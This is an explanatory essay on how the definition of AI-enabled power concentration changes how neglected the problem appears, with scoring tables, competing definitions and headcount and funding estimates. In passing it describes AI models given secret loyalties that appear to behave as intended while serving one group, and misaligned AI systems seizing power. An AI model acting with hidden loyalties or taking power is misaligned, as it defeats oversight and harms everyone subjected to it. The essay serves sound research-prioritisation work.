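# How the definition of AI-enabled power concentration decides whether it counts as neglected

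## What neglectedness measures and why the definition of the problem matters

AI-enabled power concentration is the prospect that a small group of people uses advanced AI to gain extreme and lasting power over everyone else. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on where their work would do the most good, ranks it among the most pressing problems in the world, partly because it is neglected, meaning that few people and little money go to it. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar writes that plenty of people already work on the concentration of power in general, including civil servants, lawyers, academics and campaigners, but hardly anyone works on the AI-enabled kind. She knows of a few dozen people who do, at a handful of organisations, and not all of them work on it full time.

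Both statements can be true, and whether they show neglect depends on how the problem is defined. The narrow problem is the risk of extreme power concentration driven specifically by AI. The broad problem is all harmful concentration of political and economic power, including authoritarianism and inequality. With the same people doing the same work, the narrow problem looks almost entirely neglected and the broad one looks crowded.

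Anyone who wants to do something large today needs many other people to cooperate. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Rulers need officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them, and officials and soldiers sometimes refuse. 80,000 Hours argues that if AI systems could do all of that work, a small group could seize a government without anyone else's help, and strikes and uprisings would become less effective because people would have no valuable labour to withhold.

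### Where the framework came from

"Neglected" has a technical meaning here that comes from philanthropy. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was working on GiveWell Labs, which later became the funder Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. In Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*, he complained that big foundations take great care in choosing grants but almost none in choosing causes, which they pick "from the heart". He suspected that the choice of cause accounts for most of the variation in how much good a philanthropist does.

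Karnofsky (2012), in *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, proposed listing all the causes one might work on and choosing among them based on potential impact and underinvestment by other philanthropists. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, used three criteria: importance, tractability and crowdedness. He admitted that his team could assess each only at fairly low resolution.

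The mathematics dates from the end of 2014, when Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, derived a formula for the expected benefit of a dollar spent on research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance (*Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, 2014). 80,000 Hours worked with staff at the institute to quantify the three criteria, and renamed them scale, solvability and neglectedness. Solvability was the last to be quantified. According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, it was a qualitative score until the organisation redefined it as the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve.

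80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends estimating cost-effectiveness directly where the data exist, as health economists do when they compare treatments by the years of healthy life that each dollar buys. The data mostly don't exist for political advocacy, original research, or any field in which nobody yet knows what works. AI-enabled power concentration arguably fits all of these descriptions. In such cases, the three factors are a rough substitute for a direct estimate.

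### The three factors and how they multiply

In plain English, scale is how much better the world would be if the whole problem were solved. Solvability is the share of the problem that a doubling of the effort on it would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the formal versions as three fractions (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

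- scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources
- neglectedness = percentage rise in resources ÷ each added person or dollar

Multiplying the fractions cancels the share of the problem solved and the percentage rise in resources, which leaves the good done by each added person or dollar. This is the marginal value of the work, meaning the good that one more person or dollar does, given what others already spend.

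Suppose that solving a problem completely would save 100,000 lives, and that the world spends $10 million a year on it. Suppose also that doubling this spending would solve 10% of the problem, or about 0.1% for each 1% increase. An extra $100,000 then raises spending by 1%, solves 0.1% of the problem and saves 100 lives, at $1,000 a life. If the world already spent $10 billion a year instead, the same $100,000 would raise spending by only 0.001% and save a tenth of a life in expectation, at $1 million a life. The donation does a thousandth as much good because more is already being spent, even though the problem is just as bad and doubling the spending would solve just as much of it.

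The third fraction is the simplest of the three. One extra dollar on top of a budget of R dollars raises it by one part in R, so neglectedness is just the reciprocal of whatever total goes into the count. Leave something out of R and the problem looks more neglected by exactly that proportion. (Changing the definition can shift the other two factors as well, and 80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must describe the same problem.)

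A high neglectedness score is not enough by itself to make a problem a priority. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets roughly 100 times the annual research funding, over $80 billion against $800 million. Tuberculosis research therefore gets about a twelfth as much per death as cancer research. That gap is still large, but it is much smaller than the gap in total spending because tuberculosis causes fewer deaths.

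### Diminishing returns

The standard reason for considering how much other people already spend on a problem is diminishing returns. In the usual illustration, fruit pickers start with what they can reach from the ground, then need a ladder, and each further apple takes more effort than the last. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* applies the same reasoning to doing good. People take the best opportunities first, so someone who joins a crowded problem later has only worse ones to choose from.

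Global health provides some evidence for this. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, in the 2000s, vaccinating more children in Sub-Saharan Africa would have cost about $300 in today's money for each life saved. Organisations such as Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now save a life for around $3,000.

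The framework needs something more specific than "returns diminish", though. It needs a shape for the curve, and the usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic: each *doubling* of effort buys the same amount of progress. Going from $1 billion a year to $2 billion costs $1 billion. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion costs ten times as much and solves the same share of a comparable problem. So a problem with ten times the resources is roughly ten times harder for one more person to dent. (On a logarithmic curve the first 1% of a doubling does a bit more than a hundredth of the work, about 1.4 hundredths, so the invented example above slightly undersells both donations. The error is the same for both and drops out of the comparison.)

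80,000 Hours considers logarithmic returns the most plausible, but allows that returns might fall off somewhat faster or slower. It also says returns may *increase* while an issue is still extremely small, meaning fewer than 100 people work on it. The organisation counts only a few dozen people working on the narrow problem, so this exception covers it. If returns do increase at that size, the next recruit would add less to a field of thirty people than to a field of sixty, other things equal, and the field's small size would no longer be a reason to join it.

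It is unclear how seriously to take the idea that very small fields have increasing returns. 80,000 Hours doubts it, partly because the first people to work on a new problem also find out whether it can be solved, and that information is valuable in itself. Coefficient Giving reports from its last decade of grantmaking that the first dollars into a neglected field can have an especially large effect. This is one funder's impression of its own grants, so it deserves modest weight, but it does support the usual view that returns diminish.

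### Neglected for good reasons or bad ones

80,000 Hours adds that neglect is a good sign only if other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. The obvious bad reason is that they don't care about whoever the problem harms. The organisation's favourite example is future generations, who can neither vote nor pay. In 2012, Karnofsky similarly looked for causes that lack "constituents", meaning people who could get the change they need by buying it or by pressuring a government.

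People can also have good reasons to neglect a problem. Ageing lies behind almost two thirds of the world's ill health, and only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent its causes. But many scientists believe those causes are very hard to do anything about, and 80,000 Hours treats that belief as a major reason against entering the field now. When informed people avoid a field because they expect to fail, its neglect is partly evidence that the problem is hard to solve.

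There seem to be both bad and good reasons why few people work on AI-enabled power concentration. People rarely prepare for a kind of disaster they have never seen, and they avoid topics that make them look odd, so we would expect too few people to work on it even if the danger were real. But clumsy work could backfire. Publicity about how a small group could take power might give ideas to people who want to do so, or start a race to seize power first. For that reason, and because the field is so young, 80,000 Hours thinks that most people should for now bear the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. The low headcount is therefore partly deliberate, so we can't attribute all of it to oversight.

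A crowded field also doesn't rule a problem out. Coefficient Giving now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and says it will work in crowded areas if they are important enough.

### The scoring table

Spending varies widely between problems. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming. To handle this range, the organisation scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, it can add the three scores instead of multiplying three fractions. The neglectedness scores are as follows.

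| Score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or less |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million |

80,000 Hours calls this the "crowdedness score", confusingly, since a high number means an uncrowded problem. In the spending column, the score is 22 minus twice the base-10 logarithm of annual dollars. Ten million dollars (10⁷) therefore scores 22 − 14 = 8, and ten billion (10¹⁰) scores 22 − 20 = 2. If spending and staff give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, reasoning that most of the resources are in that column. Unless somebody has searched thoroughly, it also assumes that at least $1 million a year goes to any problem, which in practice caps the score at 10.

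The difference between $10 million and $10 billion, a factor of 1,000, is thus worth six points of neglectedness. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their *total* scores differ by four points or more, and treats a difference of three or less as a close call. Six points of neglectedness are therefore enough to decide a comparison if scale and solvability are held constant. The organisation's profile of power concentration assesses scale, neglectedness and solvability in words, without scores, so a reader who wants a number has to choose a row in the scoring table.

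### Whose effort goes into the total

Choosing a row means choosing whose effort to count, and the people who built the framework have not always counted the same groups. In 2012 Karnofsky was looking for underinvestment by other philanthropists. Coefficient Giving now looks at attention from donors, businesses and governments. Much of the general work on power concentration happens in courts, legislatures and ministries, so those two rules could give very different totals. Karnofsky noted in 2014 that "crowded" combines several questions. A policy area may get plenty of academic research but hardly any work from think tanks, or plenty of money from interest groups but little from foundations.

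An early definition did offer a way to decide which work belongs together. GiveWell (2013), in *Refining the goals of GiveWell Labs*, defined a cause partly by the people who work on it. They are likely to interact with one another, and judging their work takes knowledge of overlapping subjects. Whether checking AI models for secret loyalties to their makers belongs to the same cause as monitoring elections would then depend partly on whether the people doing this work ever need to talk to each other. But 80,000 Hours compares problems rather than causes, and a problem isn't defined by who works on it.

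Its usual practice is to count only direct effort, meaning the people and money deliberately aimed at the problem, and to account for indirect help from people with other aims in the solvability score. This rule is sensible once the problem has been defined, because the definition determines which people and money to count. For example, a lawyer who spends her career defending the independence of judges works directly on the broad problem. Her work is at best indirect help on the narrow one, so her salary is left out of the total, even though her job hasn't changed.

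## Where the line around AI-enabled power concentration can be drawn

Whether that lawyer counts depends on the definition of AI-enabled power concentration, and people who write about AI and power use at least five. All five describe futures in which most people lose their say over how they live, but they differ on who ends up with the power, how much they have and how long they keep it.

### The definitions in use

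80,000 Hours defines AI-enabled power concentration very narrowly, as a situation in which only a few people get to make "all of the important decisions about the future". Not even the world's most powerful government has that much power today, so a successful coup against it wouldn't be enough by itself. 80,000 Hours treats such a coup as a step towards that outcome, or as the final step if power is already very concentrated.

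Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, uses similar wording. The grantmaker is worried that AI will enable a small group to "gain durable control over the lives of everyone else".

*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, covers a narrower event, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours describes three ways this could happen in a country whose military relies on AI. The military might train its AI systems to obey the head of state rather than the law. Someone might hack the systems. Or someone might have given them a secret loyalty, so that they appear to behave as intended while serving one person or group.

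Stable totalitarianism is an older worry that 80,000 Hours covers in a separate profile, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. A totalitarian state enforces the complete subservience of its whole population. A stable one lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity", although elsewhere on the page a few centuries seem to be enough.

The fifth definition doesn't require anyone to rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems", chiefly the economy, culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and cooperation. That need disappears as AI takes over the work. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little need to keep its citizens productive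 or content, much as some governments funded by oil can ignore theirs. People might stay rich and lose only their influence, or they might eventually struggle to afford food and energy.

### Five choices that set the boundary

The table compares the definitions on whether AI must be the cause, how extreme the concentration must be, how long it must last, whether the holders of power must be human, and whether anyone must intend the result.

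| Definition | AI the cause? | How extreme? | How long? | Human holders? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Yes | A few people make all the important decisions | No minimum, but probably hard to reverse | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yes | Control over everyone else's lives | Durable | Yes | Not necessarily |
| AI-enabled coups | Yes | One government is enough | No minimum | Yes | Yes |
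| Stable totalitarianism | No | Total subservience, in at least one large country | Centuries or more | At first | Yes |
| Gradual disempowerment | Yes | Humanity loses meaningful influence | Effectively irreversible | No | No |

**Whether AI must be the cause.** Only the definition of stable totalitarianism leaves out AI. This may matter little in practice, because 80,000 Hours thinks most plausible routes to it, and possibly all, involve advanced AI. But genetic screening is another possible route. The economist Bryan Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government emerging in the next thousand years, and lasting for a thousand more, at 5%. He raised this to 10% for a world with cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality traits and extensive government regulation of it. A lawyer working on genetic screening could therefore be working against stable totalitarianism without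 working on AI.

The requirement that a problem be "about AI" is also somewhat ambiguous, since it could apply to the threat or to the work. Longview Philanthropy requires only that the threat involve AI. It turns away projects on existing inequalities or general technology policy, but it accepts defences that aren't specific to AI, because many checks and balances work against any would-be ruler. A project to strengthen a legislature's control over the army could presumably qualify if the applicants explained which AI-driven threat it would guard against. The same project wouldn't qualify if the work itself had to be about AI.

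**How extreme the concentration must be.** Suppose a government used AI to keep one large country in total subservience for a thousand years. That would be stable totalitarianism, but other countries would still be making important decisions, so it wouldn't be extreme power concentration as 80,000 Hours defines it. Now suppose that a dozen well-meaning people ran the whole world and left everyone else free to live as they liked. That would meet the 80,000 Hours definition without being totalitarian. (80,000 Hours doesn't think that rulers like these are likely, and thinks their rule would still be bad, partly because nobody else would have a say.)

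Even "small group" is vague. Hadshar reports that some researchers worry mainly about one person or a handful of people ending up in charge, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. An oligarchy of two thousand executives and officials would be a central example of power concentration for the second set of researchers but a marginal one for the first.

The definitions differ less than they seem to on how long the concentration of power must last. 80,000 Hours doesn't set a minimum, but expects extreme concentration to be very hard to undo, partly because an AI-run government could outlive its founder. Duration does affect who counts as working on the problem. People who oppose today's authoritarian governments usually want change within years or decades, and few are thinking about the next thousand years.

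A definition can require that the holders of power be human. 80,000 Hours restricts its profile in this way, though it admits that the distinction isn't clean, because many scenarios would involve both humans and AI systems gaining power. It gives three reasons for the restriction: some dynamics are specific to humans, finer divisions are helpful, and it already had profiles on AI systems gaining power. The third reason concerns how the site organises its pages, but it still affects how many researchers are counted as working on the problem, because someone who tries to stop AI systems from seizing power for themselves counts toward a different one.

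One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the danger of a human coup is hard to separate from the danger of an AI takeover. Anyone who attempted such a coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out and couldn't easily use other humans to keep those systems in check, so the attempt would make it very easy for misaligned systems (ones with goals their makers didn't intend) to take power for themselves. If this is right, preventing human coups also prevents some AI takeovers, and counting each researcher under only one of these problems will understate the effort on the other. The line is also unclear for stable totalitarianism, because a dictator might leave an AI system in control of the state after his death, with instructions to pursue his goals forever, and it isn't obvious whether a human would then hold power.

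One way to draw the line is by whether anyone must intend the outcome. A coup requires people who plan it, and so does stable totalitarianism, at least in 80,000 Hours' rough estimate for the next century. That estimate multiplies a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that they succeed, which gives about 0.3%. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to plan it. Kulveit and colleagues point to ordinary incentives that already exist, such as companies resisting regulation to protect their profits and countries competing over AI research. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents.

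People can take power slowly and on purpose, so intent is separate from speed. In an invented story by 80,000 Hours, the executives of two AI companies spend several years steering a government council through the AI advisers it relies on. By the end they could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. Intent and speed are easy to confuse because the usual contrast is between slow drift and sudden seizure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, contrasts gradual disempowerment with accounts in which AI systems rapidly take control.

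### Disagreement over the routes

Agreeing on a definition wouldn't settle the boundary, because researchers disagree about how power would become concentrated. Hadshar wants to know the relative importance of three routes: power grabs, gradual disempowerment, and the "intelligence curse". Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the last term for people losing their economic leverage over governments and companies when AI earns the money. Hadshar also observes that many interventions help with only one of the three.

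We usually count people as working on a problem if their work could plausibly reduce it, so who counts here depends on what we think the main danger is. If power grabs are nearly the whole danger, the relevant people are those who audit AI models, decide who can command autonomous weapons, or train AI to follow the law. If the main danger is lost economic leverage, specialists in tax and labour economics also become relevant, and model auditors start to seem peripheral. Two people could therefore accept the 80,000 Hours definition word for word and still disagree about who is working on the problem.

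80,000 Hours includes power grabs, economic forces and what it calls epistemic interference, meaning the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. It includes all three because they could reinforce each other. Someone who takes over a leading company can use it to get rich and control information, wealth buys the influence needed for further power grabs, and a confused public is less able to resist either.

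This is a good argument for a wide boundary, but it's hard to know where to stop applying it. Weak courts and existing fortunes would presumably make an AI-enabled power grab easier too. If work on one route counts because that route feeds the others, then work on courts and inequality seems to count for the same reason, and the narrow problem starts to become the broad one. 80,000 Hours separates them by asking whether people are focused on *extreme* concentration driven by AI. Because this test depends on what people are aiming at, it can exclude work that would help.

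People who worry mainly about power grabs also disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state is the greater threat. 80,000 Hours warns that more government oversight of AI companies could make a company takeover harder and a government takeover easier. A civil servant who designs such oversight might therefore reduce the risk in one camp's view and increase it in the other's.

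### Five workers

Five example workers can be used to compare the definitions: a scholar who studies democratic backsliding (elected leaders dismantling the checks on their power), a competition lawyer who studies cloud computing, a lawyer who drafts limits on AI surveillance, an engineer who audits models for hidden loyalties, and an economist who designs redistribution for a time after automation. None of the definitions lists the jobs that count, so the judgments below are inferences from the wording and from the kinds of work each source recommends. They follow the rule that only direct effort counts.

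| Worker | 80,000 Hours | Longview Philanthropy | AI-enabled coups | Stable totalitarianism | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding scholar | Out | Depends | Out | Out | Out |
| Competition lawyer | Depends | Depends | Out | Out | Out |
| Surveillance lawyer | Depends | In | Depends | Out | Depends |
| Model auditor | In | In | In | Out | Out |
| Redistribution economist | Depends | In | Out | Out | In |

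Longview's definition clearly covers three of these people, and the 80,000 Hours definition clearly covers one, even though the two sound alike. The coup and gradual disempowerment definitions each cover one person, but not the same person. Stable totalitarianism covers nobody, because none of the five focuses on regimes that last for centuries. 80,000 Hours is similarly strict when it says it knows of nobody who works directly on stable totalitarianism, even though many organisations defend democracy.

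The model auditor is the easiest case. 80,000 Hours recommends checking models for secret loyalties, and Longview Philanthropy makes this a priority area, suggesting measures such as tamper-evident records of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and auditable logs of its training. Only stable totalitarianism and gradual disempowerment leave her out. Gradual disempowerment does so because it can happen without anyone plotting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans can gradually lose influence while every AI system does exactly what its designers asked, in which case her audits would find nothing wrong. Her work also makes it harder for AI systems to tamper with their successors' goals, so she could be counted under AI takeover too, and adding the two fields together would then count her twice.

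The verdicts on the economist are almost the reverse. His work does nothing to stop a coup, but Longview asks for work on new systems of taxation and redistribution because it fears that governments funded by AI will lose touch with their citizens. Gradual disempowerment covers his work too, though Kulveit and colleagues would have doubts about some of his plans, because people who come to live on state payments lose leverage over the state while it gains leverage over them. 80,000 Hours points out that in a world of extreme power concentration, people could be materially better off than today's richest and still have no political power. Under its definition, a plan that protects only people's incomes doesn't address the problem, but one that also protects their bargaining power would.

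The surveillance lawyer drafts model laws on domestic AI surveillance, which Longview asks for. But Longview also wants applicants to look beyond the AI of mid-2026 and to take seriously the possibility of systems that outperform human experts at nearly all cognitive work. A lawyer who is thinking only about today's surveillance systems might not qualify, even if she drafts much the same bill as a colleague who does. The other definitions also depend on her purpose. A head of state who can monitor every judge and opponent is better placed to stage a coup, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could let a state shut down protests before they have any effect. Her work counts as direct effort on either problem if she is trying to prevent it, and as indirect effort if she is concerned about privacy for its own sake.

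The scholar of democratic backsliding is outside the 80,000 Hours definition because he works on what it calls more moderate forms of power concentration. His work could still count as the study of coups, since experts include cases in which a head of state makes himself dictator, and 80,000 Hours concedes that the line between this and backsliding is "blurry and political". He is excluded mainly because the leaders he studies don't use AI to concentrate power. If one of them used obedient AI systems to get around the courts and the civil service, the scholar would be studying an AI-enabled coup with the same expertise he has now. Longview might fund him before that happened, since it accepts general defences, but he would have to show how his work bears on a threat from AI.

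The competition lawyer is the hardest to place. In an invented story from 80,000 Hours, two AI companies propose a merger that would give them 60% of the computing power used to train and run AI systems in the United States. The president suggests blocking it, but economic models predict collapse and China pulling ahead, and the suggestion is quietly dropped. Competition lawyers work on blocking mergers like that, so her work seems to count if she studies who controls the computing power behind the most advanced AI, but if she studies whether cloud companies overcharge customers who want to switch provider, she is working on ordinary market power. Longview's priority area on computing concerns which *countries* have it, so she would probably need to argue that her work stops a few people from getting exclusive access to the best AI. If the concern is gradual disempowerment, her work might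 even do harm. Kulveit and colleagues think competitive pressure is one of the main reasons companies will hand decisions to AI, since those that insist on human oversight will fall behind. Breaking up a dominant cloud provider could add to that pressure, even as it makes it less likely that any one company ends up in control.

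## People and money devoted to the AI-specific problem

Every published headcount for the narrow problem is based on someone's impression. In the best-known one, from the 80,000 Hours profile, Rose Hadshar estimates that a few dozen people were working on it around September 2025. She counts anyone 80,000 Hours knows of who is trying to reduce this particular risk, full-time or part-time.

According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, "only tens of people" focus directly on the problem. The chapter cites web pages archived in January 2026, so it is a few months newer than the profile. Its footnote for the figure leads to a statistical history of the world economy, evidently by mistake, so readers can't check where the number came from. The figure is probably the profile's impression repeated, so it shouldn't count as a second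 piece of evidence.

A lower, informal guess from 2026, by someone who works in the field, is that perhaps a dozen people work on the problem full-time. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) says only that "relatively few" organisations work on the risk.

These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they are based on different counting rules. Suppose twelve people work on the problem full time and another two dozen give it a day or two a week. That makes a few dozen people by Hadshar's rule and twelve by the stricter one, and the whole group does the work of about twenty full-time staff.

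Everyone who offers these numbers wants the field to grow, and a small headcount helps their case. Stead and Hobbs hope their framework will encourage more researchers to enter the field, and 80,000 Hours thinks much more effort is warranted, though it advises most people to stay out for now. This is a weak reason to doubt the numbers, since people inside a tiny field are also the most likely to know its size. A more serious worry is that they can count only the people they have heard of. They could easily miss a constitutional lawyer who writes about AI and emergency powers but has never met anyone at 80,000 Hours.

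The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, issued *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a call for proposals with deadlines in 2024, partly to learn who was working on the problem. It chose thirteen projects to fund. The winners include a newsroom in California, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. An insider asked who works on the problem would probably not name any of these three first, and it is unclear whether all the winners should be counted as working on it.

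### A count from reports and grants

Organisations seldom publish how their staff divide their time, so any count from public records will be rough. A count could start with Forethought, the Oxford research group that published *AI-enabled coups* and studies how AI might change society. A 2025 count of the whole AI safety field, which 80,000 Hours cites for another purpose, lists eight staff at Forethought, but the group studies much more than power concentration. Tom Davidson, listed first of the report's three authors, also estimates how much AI could speed up AI research, so even he may not work on power concentration full-time.

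Formation Research, which had two staff in the same 2025 count, is a clearer case. It works on "lock-in", meaning power structures that become fixed for very long periods, and its Future of Life Institute grant pays for a model that forecasts how likely different kinds of lock-in are. EuroSafeAI, a small group also working on the problem, adds at least one person. Stead and Hobbs add two more, though they say they are just beginning to work in this area.

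The other Future of Life Institute grants are harder to classify. One project reviews laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance and maps the most likely routes to power concentration. Another is building an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and the *Bulletin* is investigating how AI developers gain influence over politics, information and the military. These three seem close enough to the narrow problem. The Institute for Law & AI is helping the Institute for Security and Technology work out when national security should affect antitrust cases against AI companies, which is again the competition lawyer's problem. CalMatters, a California newsroom, tracks AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions, which look like ordinary corporate influence unless someone connects them to a more extreme outcome.

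The table expresses this as ranges. It counts one person per grant and omits Formation Research from the grants row to avoid counting it twice.

| Group | Full-time only | Any substantial share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 0–3 | 3–8 |
| Formation Research | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSafeAI | 0–1 | 1 |
| Stead and Hobbs | 0–2 | 2 |
| Staff who run the grant programmes | 0–1 | 1–2 |
| Other Future of Life Institute grants | 0–2 | 3–12 |
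| Total | 2–11 | 12–27 |

The ranges are judgments, and the full-time column is close to guesswork. Most of the width in the other column comes from uncertainty over whether all of Forethought's staff and all of the institute's grants belong to the field. Counting all of both more than doubles the total.

Some people are missing from both columns. AI companies and governments may employ staff who work on this but don't publish, and private donors may support individuals whose names aren't public. Some of the funded projects will also employ more than one person. A modest allowance for these people would bring the second total up to Hadshar's few dozen, so her impression seems about right, if perhaps a little high.

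A headcount could also be too high, because adding up the names on the main publications could count the same few people more than once. Hadshar, for example, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, co-wrote the coups report and commented on a draft by Stead and Hobbs.

### The $4 million programme

Funding for the problem is a little better documented than the number of people working on it. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grantmaking round on the problem, the Future of Life Institute's $4 million programme.

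The institute planned to give away between $1 million and $4 million in total, to projects lasting up to three years, and has since allocated the funds. Spread evenly over three years, the $4 million maximum comes to about $1.3 million a year. Neglectedness depends on annual effort, so counting the full $4 million as one year's spending could overstate the programme's annual funding by a factor of three.

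The largest grant also fits the narrow problem poorly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*, the institute recommended $1,661,750 for OpenMined, more than three times the top of the $100,000 to $500,000 range it had expected for each project. OpenMined is building a system that lets news organisations, research institutions and other data owners keep control of their material and collect a payment each time an AI system queries it. This could shift some bargaining power away from AI companies, but a dozen people could still make all the important decisions even if publishers were paid fairly. The project's summary doesn't mention that possibility.

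If the institute stayed within its ceiling, OpenMined received at least 41% of the money. That left at most $2.34 million for the other twelve projects, an average of about $195,000 each, and several of those are also doubtful cases. The programme therefore probably spent well under $1 million a year on work that clearly addressed the narrow problem.

The Future of Life Institute's programme was always broader than the 80,000 Hours definition. The institute invited work on redistributing income, publicly owned AI and new ways to find out what the public wants, and the dangers it listed included AI systems taking over with no human in charge. The programme was narrower in one respect, because the institute warned applicants against projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms" without addressing what AI changes. It would probably have rejected a plan to strengthen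 a legislature's control over the army, though Longview Philanthropy might consider one. The two funders use nearly the same name for the problem but would arrive at different totals for spending on it.

80,000 Hours adds that more funding is available privately, but doesn't say how much. The headcounts allow a rough estimate of spending, assuming a full-time researcher costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. The lowest total in the table, two people, would cost $400,000 a year, and the highest, 27 people all working full time, would cost $5.4 million. Even three dozen full-time staff, which is more than anyone claims, would cost $7.2 million. Unless a large sum is unreported, annual spending on the narrow problem was probably no more than $10 million before Longview's grants.

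### Longview's 2026 call

In its 2026 call, Longview Philanthropy offered typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months and said it would consider larger ones if the work justified them. A grant of $2 million a year for 18 months would total $3 million, three quarters of the Future of Life Institute's ceiling for its entire programme. Applications closed on 2 July 2026. The call gives no total budget and lists no awards, so outsiders can't yet tell how much funding it adds.

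Longview named twelve priority areas. Four concern AI systems and the companies that build them: foundational research on the threat, secret loyalties, company policies, and AI that follows the law. Another four concern the state: autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, oversight of government AI, and building computing capacity in democracies. The other four are monitoring new developments, political economy, AI tools that inform citizens, and field-building.

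Longview prefers proposals that focus tightly on the AI-driven threat, rather than on AI safety or existing inequalities, but this isn't strictly a condition of eligibility. The formal exclusions are mostly partisan proposals, attempts to influence elections, and applicants in certain countries. In practice the preference probably works much like a rule, since applicants will write their proposals to fit it.

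Longview also says that most of its areas "already have active research communities". Yet in the same document, under field-building, it calls the area nascent and says that not enough people work on it directly. The people who wrote the document know the field and are about to spend money on it.

Autonomous weapons can have an active research community even if few people work on the AI-specific problem. Longview says it is less interested in whether humans keep meaningful control over today's weapons, whether those weapons comply with the laws of war, whether they spread to armed groups, or whether they could escalate a crisis. Much of the existing community works on those topics. Longview wants researchers to ask what happens when far more autonomous systems make up a large part of an army and very few humans are left in the chain of command. Someone who has spent a career on drones and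 the laws of war therefore belongs to the existing community but doesn't count toward the narrow headcount.

Much the same is true of surveillance lawyers, labour economists and people who audit government software. If Longview is right that these fields mainly need to take future AI progress more seriously, the narrow problem has too few people thinking about that progress, but it may already have enough people with the relevant training. That shortage should be much quicker to fix than one in a field where nobody has the expertise.

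### The comparison with alignment and control

The figure of "a few dozen" people is usually compared with the number working on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as their makers intend, and control, which aims to prevent disaster if they don't. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control, and calls AI-enabled power concentration "far more neglected again".

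That figure comes from the 2025 count of the AI safety field, which found about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, for a total of 1,100. Many of the 500 therefore don't do alignment or control research in the ordinary sense, and the number of people in the field who do is probably closer to 600 than to 1,000.

The two fields also overlap. The 1,100 includes Forethought and Formation Research, so some people are in both headcounts. They are a tiny share of the 1,100 but could be a third or more of the people working on power concentration. The larger count is uncertain as well. It relies on estimates of each organisation's staff, and a researcher at one university centre put the number there at 18 when the count had 10. It also misses people who work on AI safety at organisations that don't use the label, a weakness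 it shares with Hadshar's figure.

There are about 600 full-time technical researchers, compared with between two and eleven people working full-time on power concentration, a ratio of more than fifty to one. Even if the table missed two thirds of the latter group, the ratio would still be about eighteen to one. So under the narrow definition, power concentration seems much more neglected than alignment.

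The money comparison is much less reliable. A chart in the same chapter puts spending on alignment and control at $1 billion a year, but 80,000 Hours explains that this is an upper estimate, accurate only to an order of magnitude, and that the true amount could be a lot lower. Divided among 1,000 people, it comes to $1 million each, which is too much for salaries alone, though computing costs may account for part of the difference. Comparing the $1 billion with the $4 million programme doesn't show that alignment gets 250 times as much, because the $1 billion is a high estimate of annual spending and the $4 million is the maximum for a single programme that could run for three years.

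### How quickly the counts could go out of date

Hadshar's figure was about ten months old when Longview's call closed, and grants from that call alone could make it out of date. If Longview made one grant in each of its twelve areas, grants at the bottom of the typical range would total $1.2 million a year and pay for about six people, again at $200,000 each. Grants at the top would total $24 million a year and pay for 120. Grants of $500,000 a year, nearer the low end, would total $6 million and pay for about 30 people, enough to double a field of a few dozen.

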